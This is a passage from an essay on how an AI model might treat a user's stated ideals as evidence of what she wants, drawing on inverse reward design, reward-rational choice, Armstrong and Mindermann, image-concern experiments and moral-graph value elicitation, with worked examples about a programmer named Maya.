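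Delay is a promising option. Schelling calls it the law's chief mechanism against impulsive decisions, because it stops people from acting on impulses that pass before the wait is over. Twenty minutes might be enough for Maya to find the bug, or to notice that she is too tired to care. But the wait would be maddening if she needed her program to work in ten, so the assistant can ask, "Do you want to try for 20 minutes first?" and accept a no.

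Maya could justify a stronger response from the AI by writing a better request, such as "For the next two weeks, if I ask for finished code on my hobby project, give me a hint and make me wait 20 minutes. If I say it's for work, give me the code straight away." This specifies the situation, the response, an end date and an exception for work. She could still get hobby code straight away, but she would have to lie about what it was for.

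If she wanted a firm refusal, she could ask for a rule that she can cancel at any time but that stays in force until the next morning, like the phone limits. The medical standard may be too strict for this case. A doctor who overrides a competent refusal forces treatment on someone's body, while an assistant that declines to write a function leaves her free to write it herself or ask another chatbot. That makes a refusal she has set up in advance easier to defend. But before she switches the rule on, the assistant should tell her what it will do on a night when she has a deadline and let her exempt such nights.

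## How can a system treat a stated ideal as evidence?

Few people will write an instruction that careful; most will type something closer to Maya's first message. The assistant then has to work out how much the message reveals about the user. One approach is to treat the message as a choice. Maya could have typed many other things, or nothing, so the assistant can try to infer what sort of person would have typed this.

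### Reading an instruction in its context

Robotics researchers developed the idea for a similar problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a scoring rule for a robot that must reach a target. The rule rewards dirt paths over grass but doesn't mention lava, because there is none where she plans to use the robot. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the rule literally, it may drive straight in.

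They propose that the robot should treat the rule as evidence of what Alice wants. Let $w$ be what she really wants, $\tilde{w}$ the rule she wrote, and $\tilde{M}$ the setting she had in mind. Let $V_w(\tilde{w},\tilde{M})$ be how well the robot would serve her real wants if it followed the rule in that setting. The chance that she writes a particular rule is then

$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w,\tilde{M}) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde{w},\tilde{M})},$$

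where a higher $\beta$ means that she is better at writing rules. Bayes' rule turns this around, combining it with how likely each want was to begin with:

$$P(w\mid \tilde{w},\tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w}\mid w,\tilde{M})\,P(w).$$

Alice could have written the same rule whether or not she minded lava, since her view of lava made no difference in the setting she had in mind. The robot should therefore stay unsure whether she minds it. In simulations, a robot that stayed unsure and planned cautiously went around the lava.

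Maya may not have considered deadlines when she wrote "make me work things out myself". If she was thinking of her hobby project, she could have written it whether she wants hints all the time or only when she isn't in a hurry, so it gives almost no evidence of what she wants when work is due in an hour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends inverse reward design by having designers write a separate rule for each setting, which it found was easier for them and improved the robot's performance. Maya could likewise say separately what she wants for hobby projects, paid work and routine setup.

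Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same reasoning to many other kinds of behaviour, such as correcting a robot's arm or switching the robot off. Each is a choice from a set of options, $C$. If $\psi(c)$ is what the robot does in response to option $c$, and $r$ is how much the person values that, the chance of choosing $c$ is

$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

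With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The options people pass over are evidence too. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues also treat the type of feedback as a choice. If Maya went looking for the settings page on her own, that would reveal more than filling in a box the program put in front of her.

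### What a cheap statement is worth

This formula assumes that people choose their words only for their effect on the system. People who describe their ideals may also enjoy how the words sound, so the formula needs a term for that.

Suppose a program asks users whether they value working things out for themselves, and they can say yes or leave the box blank. Saying yes changes the help they get, making it worth 0.9 points more to users who hold the value and 0.9 points less to everyone else. It also makes both groups feel or look good, which is worth 1.3 points. Holders therefore gain 2.2 points and non-holders gain 0.4. With $\beta=1$, the formula predicts that 90% of holders and 60% of non-holders will say yes.

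If 40% of all users hold the value, the chance that someone who professes it really holds it is

$$P(\text{holds}\mid\text{says}) = \frac{0.9\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4+0.6\times0.6} = \frac{0.36}{0.72} = 50\%.$$

The statement raises the probability only from 40% to 50%. An assistant that ignored the 1.3 points for looking good would put it at 62%.

Now suppose that users have to do something harder, such as writing a detailed rule for hints that they can't cancel until the next morning. This costs holders 2.2 points and non-holders 2.6, because non-holders dread the evenings of debugging more. The shares who do it fall to 50% and 10%, and the probability becomes

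$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.1\times0.6} = \frac{0.20}{0.26} = 77\%.$$

Accepting the rule for hints is better evidence than only stating the value because the rule puts off most people who don't hold the value, but it may not always do so. In the study by Carrera and colleagues, about 30% of gym members accepted contracts to exercise *less*. If 30% of people who don't hold the value accepted the rule for hints, the chance that someone who accepted it holds the value would be 53%, hardly higher than for someone who only stated the value.

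Not stating an ideal can also be evidence. Only 14% of the people who leave the box blank hold the value, so failing to make this easy statement is stronger evidence than making it. Of those who decline the harder step, 27% hold the value, because many sincere people won't bother with it. An assistant can draw these conclusions only about people it has asked.

### Holding a value and wishing to hold it

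So far, the example has counted people who wish they held the value and people who don't care about it together as non-holders. Suppose that 40% of users hold the value, 35% wish they did, and 25% do neither. If 90% of the wishers but only 18% of the indifferent users profess it, the overall rate among non-holders is still 60%.

Although the statement is easy to make, it is strong evidence that the speaker wants the value. People who want the value in their lives, whether or not they live by it yet, are five times as likely to make the statement as people who don't, so it raises the chance that Maya wants the value from 75% to 94%. It is weaker evidence that she already holds the value, because holders are only 1.5 times as likely to make it as non-holders.

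An assistant can then add what it knows about Maya's behavior. Suppose holders ask for finished code on 30% of evenings, wishers on 60% and the indifferent on 80%. Suppose also that Maya asks for it on four evenings out of five. Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which gives the following.

| What the assistant knows | Holds the value | Wishes to hold it | Neither |
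|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Maya | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Her statement | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Her five evenings | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| Both | 9% | 74% | 17% |

Her evenings make it unlikely that she already lives by the value, but they are much weaker evidence that she doesn't want to. From her requests alone, the assistant would put the chance that she was indifferent at just over 50%. Her statement lowers it to 17%. This would justify reminding her of her goal, but not assuming that she would rather debug than sleep.

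These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for users of AI assistants. List experiments and randomised response can estimate how much a group exaggerates for an audience, but they can't identify which members do so. The rates will also depend on the setting. If Maya's manager can read her account, perhaps 80% of indifferent users would profess the value, and her statement would lower the chance that she is indifferent only from 25% to 23%. Multiplying the figures for each evening also assumes that the evenings are independent evidence, but five evenings before the same deadline are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

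### Why conduct can't settle the question alone

It might seem that an assistant could avoid these guesses by watching Maya for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it couldn't. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is everything that turns those wants into conduct, including mistakes and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting conduct, $\pi$, and has to find a pair for which

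$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Any conduct is consistent with any set of wants under some planner, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed conduct whatever the wants are. If Maya asks for finished code every night, at least three explanations fit perfectly.

| What Maya wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Finished code | She always gets what she wants |
| To work things out herself | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
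| Nothing in particular | She asks for code whatever she wants |

All three predict the same requests on every future evening, so more observation won't help distinguish them. Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation in such cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that extreme ones like these are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both a person's wants and their planner also gives an explanation of about the same complexity, but with the opposite goal.

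Most of us would believe that Maya is fairly sensible but gives in when she is tired. This explanation is probably more complex than the alternatives, because it has to specify each weakness and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't fully prove it, because nobody has precisely defined a reasonable explanation.

The same problem applies to Maya's statement, because typing it is also conduct. It becomes evidence only if the assistant assumes something about how people's words relate to their wants, such as that people usually describe their aims fairly accurately when they are calm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The rates in the worked example also depend on them, because researchers have to decide who counts as holding a value before they can measure how many holders profess it. They can't settle that from data alone.

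Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions. A developer could build those assumptions into a system, but the experiments on the "true self" suggest that they may not be neutral.

### When a harder question invites more posing

One way to test an ideal is to make people give something up for it. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that this can reduce posing or increase it, depending on who is watching. About 700 participants chose between taking money and sending €350 to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, enough on average to save one life. Some chose once between the donation and €100. Others filled in a list of such choices, with amounts from €0 to €200, knowing that the researchers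 would carry out only one, picked at random.

Some participants answered anonymously, while others knew people would see and judge their decisions. The table shows how many chose the donation instead of €100.

| | Single choice | List of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 59% | 48% |
| Observed | 63% | 72% |

Bénabou and colleagues had predicted this reversal. On a list, people who want to look as generous as the most generous participants have to turn down large amounts as well as small ones, and those who care only a little about their image don't bother. But a list also makes a grand gesture cheaper than it looks, so it can be worthwhile when others are watching. With amounts spread evenly from €0 to €200, someone who turns down everything up to €150 has a 25% chance of giving up nothing, because the researchers may pick a larger amount. Otherwise, this person gives up €75 on average.

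The result was statistically significant only at the 6 to 7% level, and Bénabou and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The two methods did not differ significantly when another 366 people chose between money and a university voucher, a choice that has little to do with anyone's image. Even the anonymous answers may be too generous, because people can still want to impress themselves. A review by Bénabou and Henkel lists hypothetical bias among the effects of such concerns.

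A series of trade-offs might therefore work better than one question if Maya's account is private, but worse if her manager can read it. The trade-offs would also have to be real, as they were in the experiment.

### Combining preferences about preferences

Armstrong has also proposed a way to use normative assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI would do most of the inferring about what a person wants, while people would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

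The system works from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, according to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique. A partial preference is a simple judgement that one thing is better than another, together with the situation the person had in mind. The system sorts these judgements by level, with preferences about the world at the bottom and preferences about other preferences above them. It starts at the top and updates its method after each level. The result is a utility function, which scores every way events could unfold.

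Suppose Maya's wish for the code has a weight of 3 and her wish to learn has a weight of 2. One level up, she wants her wish to learn to take priority, so the system doubles its weight to 4, and learning outweighs the code. If she also believes, at a still higher level, that people shouldn't push themselves too hard to meet their ambitions, the system would consider that belief first and might raise the weight of learning by only a quarter, to 2.5. She would then get the code.

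Unlike most methods, the scheme has a clear place for stated ideals. But working from the top down gives the most influence to the preferences that are least tested by behavior. Maya shows how she feels about code every night, but she may state a view about her own desires once and never have to act on it. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too. A designer could weight each preference by the strength of the evidence that the person has it, so that a passing remark about one's desires wouldn't outrank months of choices.

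### Which questions should an assistant ask?

An assistant can ask Maya questions instead of relying only on what she typed. Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. By this measure, the costly statement in the worked example provides about 1.7 times as much information about whether someone holds the value as the cheap one. The assistant should also consider how much effort each question takes to answer, because a user who only wants help with a bug won't tolerate many.

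Asking separately about actual and ideal preferences, as Khambatta and colleagues did, takes little effort. It might also reduce exaggeration, for the same reason that Brenner and DeLamater suggest asking about aspirations first. If it cut the share of people who claim a value among those who don't hold it from 60% to 30%, a claim to hold that value would be right 67% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking separately has this effect.

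Asking a user about a recent episode gets closer to what she actually does, though she may still overstate it, as the students did when they reported their gym visits for a recent week. Asking for details may help, because it is harder to invent the error message, the first thing she tried and the moment she gave up than to say "I usually debug it myself".

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built an interview around such details. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

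The study recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. The participant then told a chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in answering. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it, or about a time when the participant had lived by that value. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the participant pays attention to when choosing, and the participant could correct the card. The process produced a card for 97% of participants, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

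Next, participants read short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which ranks a value higher if the values that point to it are also highly ranked.

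Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even if other values ranked higher. The ranking also seemed to reflect personal experience. Among participants who had considered an abortion themselves, the most common value was "informed autonomy", and it rose in the ranking as more people voted.

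Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their cards are hard to fake, because people learn what to pay attention to only by living by a value. This would help the interview separate held values from wished-for ones, except that when participants couldn't think of a time they had lived by a value, the chatbot could ask about someone they admired for it. That question is a good way to learn about an ideal, but the resulting card looks the same as one based on experience. Nobody checked the participants' stories against their conduct either.

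The votes on wisdom probably favour ideals as well. Few people would say that someone became wiser by learning to care less about honesty, even if they'd sometimes welcome a white lie. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have led participants to agree. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could have affected the results, that some conflicts may have no wiser value that satisfies both sides, and that the method might work less well in other cultures. They hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether people would like using one.

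### Giving values more structure

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) develop this approach into what they call thick models of value. They argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and don't show why someone prefers one thing to another. Written principles such as "be helpful" can include the reasons, but any text can pass for a principle, even a slogan or a fad. A thick model has rules for what counts as a value but doesn't prescribe which values people should have, much as a grammar has rules for forming sentences but doesn't prescribe what people say.

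Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of rule. A model can accept only certain kinds of criteria, as the values cards do. It can require that a value came from dealing with real situations, or that it remains useful across many points of view. It can also require that a new value improve on an old one, for example by correcting something the old one missed.

These rules would treat Maya's ideal differently. If a value has to come from dealing with real situations, "I want to become a real programmer" may not count until she has spent some evenings working on bugs. If a value has to improve on an old one, her ideal could count earlier, as the direction she is trying to change in. Designers would have to choose between these rules, and each choice is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid. With thick models, others can at least see and dispute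 that assumption.

Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also don't settle how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think about their values or subtly manipulating them. But they suggest a conversation an assistant could try now. When a user says they're interested in healthy living, for instance, the assistant would find out whether that means enjoying physical activity or improving test results.

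The assistant could ask Maya about an evening when she fixed a bug herself and was glad she had. If she remembers the moment when the error message finally made sense, the assistant's hints should leave that kind of discovery to her. If she can't remember any such evening, her ideal is probably still a wish, and the assistant could offer her a small, easy bug to start with.
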